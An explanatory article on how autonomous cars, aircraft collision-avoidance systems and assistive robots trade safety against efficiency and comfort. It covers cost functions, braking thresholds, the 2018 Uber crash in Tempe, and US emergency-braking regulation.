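# Safety against efficiency and comfort in autonomous vehicles, aircraft and assistive robots: how the trade-offs are made and formalised

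## What do safety, efficiency and comfort mean for a machine that moves, and where do they conflict?

Automated cars, collision-avoidance systems in aircraft, and robots that help people eat or walk all choose movements while people are close by. Their designers want them to avoid harm (safety), save time and energy (efficiency), and move in ways that people inside or nearby can tolerate (comfort). Often a single movement serves all three aims. When none does, the machine has to give up some of one aim for another, and its designers must have decided beforehand how much, usually in numbers.

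### Safety and risk

*Safety aspects* (ISO/IEC, 2014), an international guide for people who draft technical standards, provides a common set of definitions. It defines harm as injury, damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as a wet road or a fork on the end of a robot arm. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. The probability depends on how much contact people have with the hazard, how likely the hazard is to lead to a dangerous event, and the chance of then avoiding or limiting the harm.

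The guide doesn't specify how to combine probability and severity. Engineers commonly multiply them to get the expected harm. If a designer counts a bruise as 1 unit and a death as 10,000, then one bruise per hundred trips and one death per million trips both come to 0.01 units per trip. Many people would not consider these risks equal, and they are equal here only because the designer set a death at 10,000 units.

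ISO/IEC define safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable", where tolerable risk is the level that society currently accepts in a given context. They call it a misunderstanding to read "safe" as protected from every hazard. One way they list to find the tolerable level is to balance absolute safety against what is achievable, and they count cost-effectiveness as a factor. The definition of safety therefore already includes a trade-off against other goals.

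Some engineers use a stricter definition, under which a machine is safe if it can never reach a bad state, even when everything around it behaves as badly as possible. Sunberg and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Improving Automated Driving through Planning with Human Internal States*, reject this definition for ordinary traffic because another driver can easily cause a collision on purpose. Engineers can therefore only make bad states unlikely in such traffic.

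How safe passengers feel is separate from how safe they are, because they cannot observe the probability of a crash and judge by what the car does. Peng, Wei and Solernou (2025), in *User comfort and naturalness of automated driving*, accordingly describe a driving style by both how the car moves and how close it comes to other things. A car might frighten its passengers by passing half a metre from a cyclist under perfect control, or move smoothly towards a person it can no longer stop for. Feeling safe and being safe can also coincide. For example, in a thesis on automated driving styles, Peng found that people, including thrill-seekers, rated a defensive, human-like style as the most comfortable, especially on more challenging roads. But those ratings record impressions, and would be the same if a sensor had begun to fail without anyone noticing.

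### Efficiency and comfort

Efficiency means reaching a goal with the least use of resources. For a car, the main resource is usually time, measured most simply as the duration of a journey or manoeuvre. Fuel or battery charge is another resource. Traffic flow, the number of vehicles that pass a point in an hour, measures the efficiency of the road as a whole, and shortening one car's journey can reduce it. For example, a car that pushes into a queue saves a few seconds but may make a dozen others brake.

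Comfort depends more on changes in speed than on speed itself. The usual measures are acceleration, in metres per second squared (m/s²), and jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, in metres per second cubed (m/s³). In *Balancing comfort and efficiency* (Carlowitz, Madigan and Goodridge, 2026), an automated car on a test track drove 41 people towards crosswalks and blind intersections and braked at 1.5, 2.5 or 3.5 m/s². Passengers generally preferred the two lower rates, but accepted 3.5 m/s² when a pedestrian came into view more unexpectedly. At the intersections, the braking rate affected comfort ratings more than the presence of an approaching vehicle did.

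Other experiments give stricter limits. In *Standards for passenger comfort in automated vehicles*, de Winkel, Irmak and colleagues (2023) asked 23 people in a moving simulator to close their eyes and rate 136 short pushes in four directions. Forward pushes of up to 0.28 m/s² felt "excellent", the border between "so-so" and "bad" lay at 1.23 m/s², and anything over 2.12 m/s², just beyond the strongest push in the experiment, counted as "terrible". For sideways pushes, each border was 0.25 m/s² lower. On this scale, the 2.5 m/s² braking that passengers on the track were content with would be "terrible". The closed eyes probably account for part of the gap, since participants said that not knowing what was coming was unpleasant in itself.

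*User evaluation of comfortable deceleration profiles for highly automated driving* (Horn, Rossner and colleagues, 2024) falls between these results. It lists earlier studies that put comfortable peak braking at 0.5 to 1.3 m/s², and the 36 passengers in its own track test gave good ratings to peaks of both 1.0 and 1.5 m/s². A working figure for everyday braking is therefore somewhere from 1 to 2.5 m/s², though passengers tolerate more when someone steps out in front of the car.

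The evidence on jerk is less settled. Horn and colleagues cite 0.53 m/s³ as the average smallest jerk that people notice, and they refer to earlier work in which jerk mattered more for comfort than acceleration. In the simulator, participants on average found pushes with higher jerk slightly more comfortable, most likely because those pushes ended sooner, but 6 of the 23 participants showed the opposite pattern. An international standard for adaptive cruise control permits braking jerk of 2.5 to 5 m/s³, depending on speed, but de Winkel and colleagues note that it gives no empirical basis for these values.

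Motion sickness comes from slow, repeated swaying over a long time, so a ride can stay under every limit for a single push and still make people ill. Reading makes it worse for many people, and passengers who don't have to drive will read. Horn and colleagues recruited 36 people, 15 of whom said that symptoms start within five minutes when they read or use a phone on curved roads. Test methods for braking comfort are still new. *Experimental Setup for the Comfort Evaluation in Automated Vehicle* (Guo, Kedia and colleagues, 2026), from the US standards institute NIST, sets out a standard test plan that varies the car's speed and the available stopping distance.

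### From sensing to control

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that, while engaged, performs the whole driving task without a human driver. It repeats a cycle many times a second, and robots and automated aircraft use a similar cycle.

Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) supply raw data. Perception software turns the data into a description of the surroundings: a box around each vehicle or pedestrian with its position, size and type, or a grid in which each cell holds the probability that it is occupied. This description is always incomplete and partly wrong. The first trade-off is in choosing how probable an obstacle must be before the software reports it.

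The next step is to predict how surrounding objects will move. The simplest methods use the laws of physics to extend each object's current motion. Others estimate which manoeuvre a driver intends, such as a left turn, and predict how it will unfold. The most elaborate account for how road users react to one another and to the automated car.

The planner then chooses what the car will do. *Design Space of Behaviour Planning for Autonomous Driving* (Ilievski, Sedwards and colleagues, 2019) divides this work into three parts. Mission planning picks the roads, behaviour planning picks manoeuvres such as "stop" or "turn left", and local planning computes a trajectory, which is a path with the time at which the car reaches each point. Control software then converts the trajectory into commands for the steering, motor and brakes.

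Designers can set a trade-off at each level of planning. The mission planner chooses between a quick motorway and a quiet road, the behaviour planner decides whether to take a gap in traffic or wait, and the local planner sets how hard to brake. Each choice limits the later ones, so once the behaviour planner has decided to take the gap, the local planner can only make the manoeuvre smoother. As Ilievski and colleagues point out, a behaviour planner that works on its own may pick a manoeuvre that the local planner cannot carry out safely. Some designs therefore compute many trajectories and then choose among them, which takes more computing time. Others replace the whole chain with a neural network trained with examples or rewards, where the trade-off is set during training and is hard to inspect. There is little to trade off at the control level, although many designs add a final check there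 that can override the planner to prevent a crash.

### How engineers write a trade-off down

A cost function is a formula that gives each possible action or trajectory a number, with lower numbers being better. For example, a shopper might add 20 pence to the price of bread for each minute of walking to the shop. Bread at £1.50 ten minutes away then scores £3.50, and bread at £2.50 one minute away scores £2.70, so the shopper chooses the nearer shop. The 20 pence is a weight, and a low enough weight would make the shopper choose the farther shop instead.

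A hard constraint is a condition that every permitted action must meet, even when this makes other goals harder to achieve. A lorry four metres high cannot pass under a bridge with 3.8 metres of clearance, however much time that route would save. A soft constraint may be broken, but doing so carries a stated penalty, such as the fine for returning a library book late.

The same requirement can be a hard constraint or a penalty. In *Toward a Holistic Multi-Criteria Trajectory Evaluation Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Naidja, Font and colleagues (2025) draw an ellipse around each vehicle that grows longer with speed, and they measure danger by how close two ellipses come or how far they overlap. Their cost function adds travel time and danger. Jerk was originally a hard constraint: no trajectory could exceed 0.9 m/s³, a limit from research on a shuttle bus. Because constrained problems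 like this are slow to solve, they replaced the limit with a penalty of zero below 0.9 and (e^(Mpx) − 1)/M above it, where x is the excess and M and p set how steeply the penalty climbs. With M and p both at 1, an excess of 0.1 m/s³ adds a penalty of about 0.1 and an excess of 3 m/s³ adds about 19. The planner can now accept a jolt if it improves safety or saves time by enough. The remaining hard constraints are mainly limits on acceleration and speed. The danger of a collision is also part of the cost function, and it rises exponentially once the ellipses overlap. In a trial at an intersection in Versailles, the planner stopped the car for 3.65 seconds to let another driver through.

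Engineers who do not want to fix a weight for each goal in advance can look at the Pareto front, the set of options that cannot be improved on one goal without getting worse on another. For example, a traveller comparing train tickets by price and duration can rule out any ticket that is both more expensive and slower than another. The remaining tickets form the front, ranging from cheap and slow to expensive and fast, and the choice among them depends on the traveller's preferences.

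Many decisions also affect later ones. A Markov decision process models a sequence of choices in which each action has a cost and leads to the next state with known probabilities. For example, someone with a houseplant uses a moisture meter to check whether the soil is dry, moist or soggy, then decides whether to water it or wait. Each choice makes tomorrow's soil more or less likely to be in each state. The solution is a policy, a rule that assigns an action to every state so as to minimise the expected total cost. Many authors use rewards instead of costs, which only reverses the sign, and multiply a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, with γ between 0 and 1, so that later rewards count for less.

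Without the meter, the plant's owner has only the leaves to go by. The problem becomes a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, which adds a list of possible observations and the probability of each one in each state. Because the planner cannot observe the true state directly, it chooses actions using a belief, which is a probability for every possible state. It updates that belief by Bayes' rule after each observation. For a car, the hidden part of the state may be a pedestrian behind a van or the patience of the driver in the next lane.

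### A worked example: stopping from 50 km/h

A vehicle braking at a constant rate a from speed v stops in a distance of v²/(2a). The following distances are for a speed of 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second) and exclude the distance travelled during any reaction time.

| Braking rate (m/s²) | Stopping distance (m) | Time to stop (s) | What the rate corresponds to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 48 | 6.9 | gentle; within the range that passengers of Carlowitz and colleagues preferred |
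| 3.5 | 28 | 4.0 | accepted when a pedestrian appears unexpectedly |
| 4 | 24 | 3.5 | "hard" braking for Sunberg and Kochenderfer |
| 8 | 12 | 1.7 | the physical limit in the same work |

If a pedestrian steps into the road 60 metres ahead, the car can brake gently and stop in time, so comfort and safety don't conflict. At 30 metres they do, because gentle braking would bring the car to the pedestrian at about 31 km/h, while braking at 3.3 m/s² would stop it just short. Between 48 and 12 metres, keeping the passengers comfortable makes the pedestrian less safe, and the danger grows as the distance shrinks. At 8 metres no braking can prevent the collision, but full braking lowers the impact speed to 29 km/h, compared with about 46 km/h under gentle braking, so harm is just as probable but much less severe.

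Efficiency depends on the speed of approach. At 30 km/h the two stopping distances shrink to 17 and 4 metres, so far fewer pedestrians can appear inside the stretch where comfort and safety conflict, but every 100 metres of road takes 4.8 seconds longer. A similar calculation determines how far a car should stay behind the vehicle in front.

Better information can ease the conflict without such a sacrifice. If the sensors detect the pedestrian at 60 metres instead of 30, a hard choice becomes easy, and every half second cut from the reaction time saves 7 metres of road. Sunberg and Kochenderfer found a related effect in simulation. Their car had to cross from the rightmost to the leftmost lane of a four-lane freeway within a kilometre, and they counted a run as unsafe if any vehicle braked harder than 4 m/s² or fell below 15 m/s. A planner that assumed all other drivers were average usually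 reached the lane but caused many unsafe runs. A planner that treated their behaviour as random and learned nothing about them was safer but never succeeded more than 80% of the time. Compared with those two, a POMDP planner that inferred from each driver's movements how aggressive that driver was typically halved the rate of unsafe situations or raised the success rate by half, which shifted the whole Pareto front. However, the simulated drivers never crashed and the planner received exact positions and speeds, so the size of the gain on a real road is unknown.

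In the same simulations, more caution did not always mean more safety. For two of the planners with a poorer model of other drivers, one increase in the penalty on danger led to a larger share of unsafe runs. Hard braking per kilometre fell, so Sunberg and Kochenderfer suspect that the more cautious car spent longer on the freeway and therefore met more trouble that it could not predict.

Comfort and time conflict more steadily, because taking any bend faster makes the ride less comfortable. The sideways acceleration in a curve is v²/r, where v is the speed and r is the curve's radius. To stay at about 1 m/s², the simulator's "so-so" limit for sideways motion, a car in a roundabout with a radius of 15 metres can go no faster than 14 km/h. At 2 m/s² it could do 20 km/h and save nearly 4 seconds on a half turn. *Comfort and Time Efficiency*, a study of recorded human driving and computed trajectories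 in roundabouts, starts from the premise that optimising for one makes the other worse.

### Cars, aircraft and assistive robots

The conflicts differ between machines, depending on whom the machine endangers, whether it can stop safely and who can take over. A car endangers its passengers and also pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers, who did not agree to ride in it. It can usually stop, though stopping in a fast lane is itself dangerous. Depending on the design, a driver, a remote operator or nobody can take over. An aeroplane endangers people on board, in other aircraft and on the ground. It cannot stop in mid-air, so it has to keep flying to escape danger, and a pilot can take over if the warning leaves enough time. An assistive robot mostly endangers the person it helps. Stopping is harmless while its arm holds a spoon clear of the person's face but dangerous while it supports part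 of their weight, and the person may lack the strength or speech needed to intervene.

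## When should a car brake for something it is not sure about?

A car's software has to judge from sensor readings whether there is a pedestrian in the road, which a stopping-distance calculation takes as given. The readings might come from a person, a drifting plastic bag or a patch of shade. The software can react to a danger that is not there, which is a false alarm, or fail to react to a real one, which is a missed detection. Better sensors can reduce both errors, but with a given set of sensors, reducing one increases the other.

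### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car, a Volvo SUV fitted with Uber's own automated driving system, was travelling at about 72 km/h. An operator in the driver's seat was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The final report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the crash from the car's own records.

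Radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 107 metres ahead. The table shows the system's output from then until it detected an emergency. The last column gives the deceleration needed to stop within the remaining distance, calculated as v²/(2d) from the recorded speed v and the distance d. This calculation is not an NTSB finding. It uses a partly estimated distance and ignores the time that brakes need to take hold.

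| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path | Approximate braking needed to stop short of her (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none | 1.8 |
| 5.2 | unknown object | stationary | 2.0 |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary | 2.5 |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the lane to the car's left | 2.7 |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternately vehicle and unknown object | alternately stationary and along the left lane | 2.8 to 3.9 |
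| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary | 4.0 |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the left lane | 4.1 |
| 1.5 | unknown object | stationary, partly in the car's lane | 6.8 |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane | 8.4 |

The changing labels mattered because the system predicted an object's movement from its past positions and a goal typical of its class. For example, it expected a vehicle in a traffic lane to continue along that lane. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, from the same investigation, the system stopped using an object's past positions whenever its class changed, so each new label left the woman with no history. An unknown object had no goal either, and the system treated it as stationary. When the label "vehicle" or "bicycle" lasted long enough to build up a little history, the system predicted that she would travel along the next lane, parallel to the car. It could predict that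 a pedestrian would cross the road outside a crosswalk, but only while it kept classifying the object as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one.

The system planned to steer right around the pedestrian 1.5 seconds before impact. By 1.2 seconds before impact, she was fully in the car's path and that plan no longer worked. Uber defined an emergency as a situation where avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² or jerk above 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the system began what Uber called action suppression. It withheld braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. It did not alert the operator that this had begun. Uber told investigators that it had added the delay because false alarms might otherwise make the car perform extreme manoeuvres unnecessarily.

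After that second, the system would brake as hard as its limits allowed if doing so could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow gradually, but would not brake hard to make the impact less severe. In Tempe the alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator took hold of the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, and the car hit the woman at 63 km/h.

The car travelled about 19 of the last 22 metres during the second in which braking was suppressed. Removing that delay would have done little unless the jerk limit had also been raised. The limit was 5 m/s³, the most that the standard for adaptive cruise control allows in everyday braking, and at that rate a car needs 1.4 seconds to build up to 7 m/s². If the system had started braking 1.2 seconds before the impact, a rough calculation puts the impact speed at 56 km/h under that limit and about 37 km/h under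 the limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted later. Both figures assume that the woman was still in front of the car when it arrived, but even a slightly later arrival might have given her time to walk clear.

### What the investigators blamed

The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It was streaming a television show, and she looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. She looked down 6 seconds before impact and looked up about a second before. An attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the woman and respond.

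The investigators also held Uber partly responsible, citing inadequate assessment of safety risks, ineffective oversight of operators and a lack of measures against automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop watching a machine that rarely fails. They attributed all three to the company's poor safety culture. Uber had cameras pointed at its operators but rarely reviewed the video, and about five months before the crash it had cut the crew of each car from two people to one. The investigators also cited weak oversight of testing by Arizona's transport department and the woman's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs.

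The NTSB's statement of probable cause does not mention the braking limits. The agency accepted that briefly suppressing a manoeuvre may be reasonable in a system still under development, where errors are expected. But it found that not braking when a crash was unavoidable made testing on public roads more dangerous, especially as Uber had removed other safeguards. One was Volvo's own emergency braking, which Uber switched off during automated driving because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritise between two sets of commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 16 km/h in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but a British test centre, Thatcham Research, recreated the crash on a track with a dummy and found that the same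 model of car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

Uber resumed testing on public roads in December 2018 with a redesigned system. It no longer suppressed braking, and it would brake hard even when that could only make a crash less severe. It kept an object's past positions when the label changed, and it allowed for people crossing outside crosswalks. Volvo's emergency braking stayed on, each car carried two people, and a camera system alerted supervisors to inattentive drivers. In Uber's simulation of the Tempe crash, the newer software began braking more than 4 seconds before the original impact and avoided the collision. The company reported no increase in false alarms, but it was then testing at no more than 40 km/h, where stopping distances are less than a third of those at 72 km/h.

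### How sure is sure enough?

Uber's engineers had to weigh needless braking against a collision. Decision theory offers a simple rule for doing this. Let p be the probability that the obstacle is real and that the car will hit it unless it brakes. Let C_false be the cost of braking for nothing, and C_miss the extra cost of not braking when the obstacle is real. If the car brakes, it risks a false alarm, with an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false. If it drives on, the expected cost is p × C_miss. Braking is the better choice when

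p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_false,

which rearranges to

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the car should brake when the probability of a real hazard exceeds 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. This threshold is about 1% if a miss is 100 times as bad, and about 0.01% if it is 10,000 times as bad. The same reasoning applies to a smoke detector or a collision alert in a cockpit.

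A threshold of 0.1% means that a car should brake even when there is almost certainly no danger. Suppose it meets ten objects a day that each have a 0.2% chance of being a real obstacle. It brakes for all ten, so passengers notice about ten needless stops a day, while only about one stop in 500, or one every seven weeks, prevents a collision. A designer who finds this unacceptable can improve the sensors so that fewer objects are doubtful, or accept that a false alarm is worse than the ratio of 1,000 implied.

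One reason it may cost more is that a driver behind might not stop in time. Suppose that a needless jolt costs 1 unit, hitting a pedestrian costs 1,000 and being hit from behind costs 200. If sudden braking in dense traffic carries a 5% chance of a rear-end crash, a false alarm costs 1 + 0.05 × 200 = 11 units on average, and the threshold rises from 0.1% to about 1.1%. On an empty road it falls back to 0.1%. The best threshold therefore depends on what is behind the car as well as what is in front of it. (Braking for a real pedestrian also risks a rear-end crash, which reduces C_miss from 1,000 to 989 but barely changes the result.)

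Uber recorded 37 crashes and incidents involving its test cars in self-driving mode between September 2016 and the Tempe crash. In 25 of them, another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The records don't give the causes, and the NTSB doesn't attribute these rear-end crashes to needless braking, so they can't be used to estimate the 5% in the example.

How bad a false alarm is also depends on how hard the car brakes. In Tempe, slowing at just under 2 m/s² from the first detection would have been enough, and passengers find that rate comfortable. If needless gentle braking counts as only 0.1 units of harm, the threshold for it falls to 0.01%. A car can therefore slow slightly on weak evidence and brake harder as the evidence grows. In an emergency, Uber's system instead held off braking for one second, however high the probability, because its designers expected the operator to brake. It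 also did not brake hard when a crash was unavoidable, and so gave no value to a slower impact.

Even so, a lower threshold alone would probably not have saved the woman in Tempe. For more than four seconds the system predicted that she would stay out of the car's path, so its estimate of the danger was far too low. The rule works only if its probabilities are accurate, and a designer needs thousands of examples to check whether events rated at 0.1% happen once in a thousand times. The weights given to the harms are just as uncertain, because no measurement can establish how many jolts are as bad as one injured pedestrian.

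### The price of waiting

A car that is unsure can also wait for more data. Suppose a type of radar echo comes from a stopped car once in 10,000 times and otherwise from harmless metal, such as a road sign. This 0.01% probability is below the 0.1% threshold, so the car should drive on. If a camera then detects a shape that is 100 times as likely to appear when a stopped car is there as when none is, Bayes' rule raises the probability to about 1%, and the car should brake. Usually the camera detects no such shape, and the car avoids a false alarm.

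But the car keeps moving while it waits, so it has to brake harder later. In the earlier case of a pedestrian 30 metres ahead of a car doing 50 km/h, braking immediately at just over 3 m/s² was enough. After half a second of waiting the car needs 4.2 m/s², and after a full second 6.0 m/s². After about 1.3 seconds it would need more than 8 m/s², roughly the physical limit, and a collision becomes unavoidable. Waiting therefore makes a false alarm less likely, but makes the braking harsher if one does occur. If the car instead brakes at 2 m/s² during the first second while it gathers data, it then needs only 4.1 m/s² to stop in time.

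Cooper and Levy (2022), in *Fast or Accurate?*, trace part of the delay to the way computers share information. They treat an automated car as a distributed system, a network of devices that each hold their own data. One camera may see a pedestrian before another does, and reconciling the two views takes time. They use an analogy from computer science, in which several photographers each capture part of a sky full of migrating birds. Because the birds move between shots, joining the photos hastily may show some birds twice, while joining them carefully takes longer. A social media site can favour speed because comments in the wrong order do little harm, and a cash machine can favour accuracy because customers will wait for a correct balance. A car needs both, and the best trade-off depends on its surroundings. On an empty country road it may be safer to spend longer checking a distant shape,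 but in a busy city an extra half second of checking could be fatal.

Cooper and Levy argue that regulators should be able to see how manufacturers make this choice, because it affects who bears the risk, but they don't propose a particular setting. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own cars, and the regulator mostly investigates defects and orders recalls afterwards. Cooper and Levy want tools to help officials set standards before cars go on sale. They also want recorded data to let crash investigators distinguish a deliberate compromise between speed and accuracy from a software bug or a broken sensor. They point out that regulators already manage similar trade-offs in fields such as public health.

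The Tempe crash partly supports their argument. The one-second delay and the two braking limits were exact numbers that an official could have questioned in advance, yet they became public only because a woman died and Uber gave its data to the investigators. At the time, developers did not have to send the federal regulator a safety self-assessment, and the NTSB recommended requiring one. However, the larger fault was that the software discarded useful information, which a regulator who examined only the balance between speed and accuracy could easily have missed.

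### Emergency braking in ordinary cars

The same decision arises in cars with human drivers, where automatic emergency braking (AEB) applies the brakes when a collision is imminent and the driver has not reacted. In May 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, adopted a standard, FMVSS 127, that makes AEB compulsory on new cars and light trucks. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) summarises the requirements. A car must avoid hitting the vehicle ahead at up to 100 km/h and must detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness. It must also apply the brakes at up to 145 km/h if about to hit a vehicle, and at up to 73 km/h if about to hit a pedestrian. NHTSA estimated that the standard would save at least 360 lives and prevent at least 24,000 injuries a year.

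The standard also includes tests intended to limit false activations, as Jacob (2026) notes in *NHTSA Proposes Delaying Mandatory Automatic Emergency Braking Requirements Until 2031*. These tests can show that a car ignores a particular harmless object, but not how often it brakes needlessly in ordinary use. To show with 95% confidence that this happens less than once in 100,000 km, a manufacturer would need about 300,000 km of driving without any needless braking. Manufacturers can choose the threshold for braking, as long as the car passes the tests.

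Carmakers objected to the standard from the start. In November 2024, NHTSA granted parts of their petitions in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) but, as Harris and colleagues explain, left the requirements largely unchanged. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents major manufacturers, sued in January 2025, and a court paused the case the following month at the government's request. NHTSA (2025) also postponed the amended rule's effective date to 20 March 2025 but did not change manufacturers' compliance deadline.

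On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed to move that deadline as well. According to CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026), large manufacturers would have until 1 September 2031 instead of 1 September 2029, and small manufacturers until September 2032 instead of September 2030. The existing dates stand unless the agency adopts the proposal as a final rule.

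The agency's main reason is missed detections. Jacob reports that in the agency's preliminary tests of 2025 model-year cars, AEB did not consistently avoid contact at high speed or in low light. Manufacturers also warn about false alarms. The head of the Alliance predicts that cars built to the current standard would behave erratically and frustrate their drivers, according to a Reuters report published in French by Boursorama (*Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*).

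Both problems grow with speed. Braking at 8 m/s² for a stationary obstacle, a car at 100 km/h needs 48 metres to stop, four times as much as at 50 km/h. The software therefore has to decide while the obstacle is farther away and the evidence is weaker. A manufacturer could pass the collision tests by lowering the threshold, which would cause more needless braking, or by fitting better sensors, which would make the car more expensive. NHTSA had estimated that the standard would cost $354 million a year, against net benefits of $5.82 to $7.26 billion over the vehicles' lifetimes. Safety advocates call the proposed delay unnecessary. As part of the proposal, the agency is inviting evidence on whether unexpected braking poses significant safety risks, according to SlashGear's *NHTSA Proposes A New Deadline For Mandatory Automatic Emergency Brakes*. Such evidence is needed to estimate C_false.

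Lorries give some idea of those risks. Land Line's *NHTSA*, an article for truck drivers on the extension, reports that the agency opened an investigation in May 2023 into certain Freightliner trucks after 18 complaints of automatic braking with nothing in the way. The investigation is still open. Some of the trucks came to a complete stop in a lane of traffic, so a false alarm can do far more harm than a jolt. Other drivers have told regulators that shadows from bridges, or guardrails on a bend, set off the brakes. The 18 complaints do not give a rate of false alarms without the number of trucks and the distance they covered.

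## Can safety, speed and comfort be added into one score, or safety be given a budget?

The threshold for braking weighs two kinds of error against each other with a single ratio. A planner that compares whole trajectories has to weigh risk, delay, jolting and energy use together, and the most common method is to add them into one cost function:

J = w_R × R + w_T × T + w_J × ∫ j(t)² dt + w_E × E

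Here R is the probability that the manoeuvre kills someone, T is the delay in seconds, j(t) is the jerk at time t, and E is the energy the car uses. The integral adds up the squared jerk over the manoeuvre, and squaring makes one sharp jolt count for more than several gentle ones. A fuller version would also include terms for injuries and damage.

The weights convert quantities with different units into a common unit. Only their ratios matter, so multiplying them all by ten changes no decision. The ratio of w_R to w_T, for example, is the delay the car will accept to remove one unit of risk. A collision-avoidance system for aircraft is also based on a sum of this kind.

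### Where the weights come from

Engineers often set weights by hand, adjusting them until the simulated car behaves sensibly. In *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Driver and Vehicle Interactions*, Li, Oyler and colleagues (2016) trained simulated motorway drivers with a weight of 10,000 on keeping other cars out of a 6-by-2-metre safety zone, 5 on speed, and 1 each on following distance and effort. Driving at the top speed of 98 km/h instead of 80 km/h earned 10 points per time step, so one breach of the zone cancelled out the gain from 1,000 such steps. They said that avoiding a breach should matter far more than anything else, but a weight of 1,000 or 100,000 might satisfy that principle equally well. They also barred some moves outright, such as changing lanes into a car alongside, because this removed obviously bad actions better than a penalty did and made training faster.

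A cost function without weights still sets an exchange rate between time and danger. Naidja and colleagues first gave travel time and danger separate weights, but their final cost function adds the two quantities unweighted. Saving one second therefore offsets one extra unit of danger, and the formula for danger determines what a unit means. With the settings they plot as an illustration, safety ellipses that just touch add as much to the total as 1 second of travel time, and an overlap of one square metre adds as much as 148 seconds.

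Another approach, inverse reinforcement learning, infers the weights from human driving. Suppose a driver takes a bend in 20 seconds with a discomfort score of 4, when they could have taken it in 18 seconds with a score of 9. If the driver minimises time plus w times discomfort, then 20 + 4w is less than 18 + 9w, so w is more than 0.4 seconds per unit of discomfort. On another bend, the same driver accepts 5 extra units of discomfort to save 3 seconds, so w is less than 0.6. Thousands of such choices can narrow the range. People are not consistent, so the algorithms usually assume only that drivers choose better options more often than worse ones.

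Learning the weights from human driving works better for comfort than for safety. Drivers choose how sharply to corner many times a day, but recordings contain almost no fatal crashes, so the weight on fatal risk has to come from how drivers behave when nothing goes wrong. That weight depends on how dangerous drivers think their behaviour is, and they may be wrong. If they speed, a planner trained on their driving will weight the time saved above the added risk. Even for comfort, human driving may not be the best model. Naidja and colleagues compared their planner's left turn with 11 turns that one driver made at the same intersection, and the planner's jerk was consistently lower.

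Official money values are a third source of weights. The US Department of Transportation (USDOT) values an hour of one person's time at $21.80 and a statistical life at $13.7 million, both in 2024 dollars, in *Preparing a Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2026), a presentation for federal grant applicants. The value of a statistical life is what a group of people would together pay to prevent one expected death among them, not the value of a particular person's life. For example, if 100,000 people would each pay $137 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 risk of death, the total is $13.7 million. USDOT's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) notes that people already take such risks into account when they choose jobs and products.

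The following invented example applies these values to a car carrying one person past a parked van that may hide a pedestrian. The energy price of 20 cents per kilowatt-hour and the charges for jerk are assumptions.

| Trajectory | Fatality risk (per billion) | Delay (s) | Cost of risk (cents) | Cost of delay (cents) | Cost of jerk (cents) | Cost of energy (cents) | Total (cents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
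| Keep speed | 10 | 0 | 13.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 13.7 |
| Ease off | 3 | 5 | 4.1 | 3.0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 7.8 |
| Slow to walking pace | 1 | 15 | 1.4 | 9.1 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 11.9 |

The planner slows down somewhat. It would keep its speed if a statistical life were valued at less than about $5 million, and slow to walking pace if it were valued at more than about $34 million. The choice is the same for any value in between, so a designer can often be confident in the decision without knowing the right value.

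Official values do not cover every term. The comfort benefits in the USDOT presentation are for walking, cycling and public transport, not the smoothness of a car ride. The department also stopped recommending a money value for carbon dioxide in May 2025, so an energy weight based on its current advice includes fuel and local air pollution but not climate effects.

### The price of ten seconds

Any pair of values for time and life implies an exchange rate between them. At $20 an hour, saving 10 seconds is worth 5.6 cents. Dividing that by $13 million per statistical life gives 4.3 in a billion, the added risk of death that would cancel out the time saved. The table shows the same calculation with official values, using $13.7 million per life. The figure for travel between cities and the rule that waiting time counts double come from a comparison of federal and state values by California's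 transport department (Caltrans, 2026).

| Whose time | Value per hour | Fatality risk worth 10 seconds (per billion) |
|---|---|---|
| One person on a local trip | $21.80 | 4.4 |
| One person travelling between cities | $28.20 | 5.7 |
| One person waiting for public transport | $43.60 | 8.8 |
| A car with the average 1.52 occupants on a local trip | $33.14 | 6.7 |

USDOT has since raised the value of a statistical life to $14.2 million for analyses in 2025 dollars. Combining that with $21.80 would bring the rate for a local trip back to about 4.3 in a billion, but would mix prices from different years. The official value was $9.1 million in 2012 and has risen with prices and real incomes. USDOT guidance has also tied the value of travel time to income, setting it as a percentage of hourly income.

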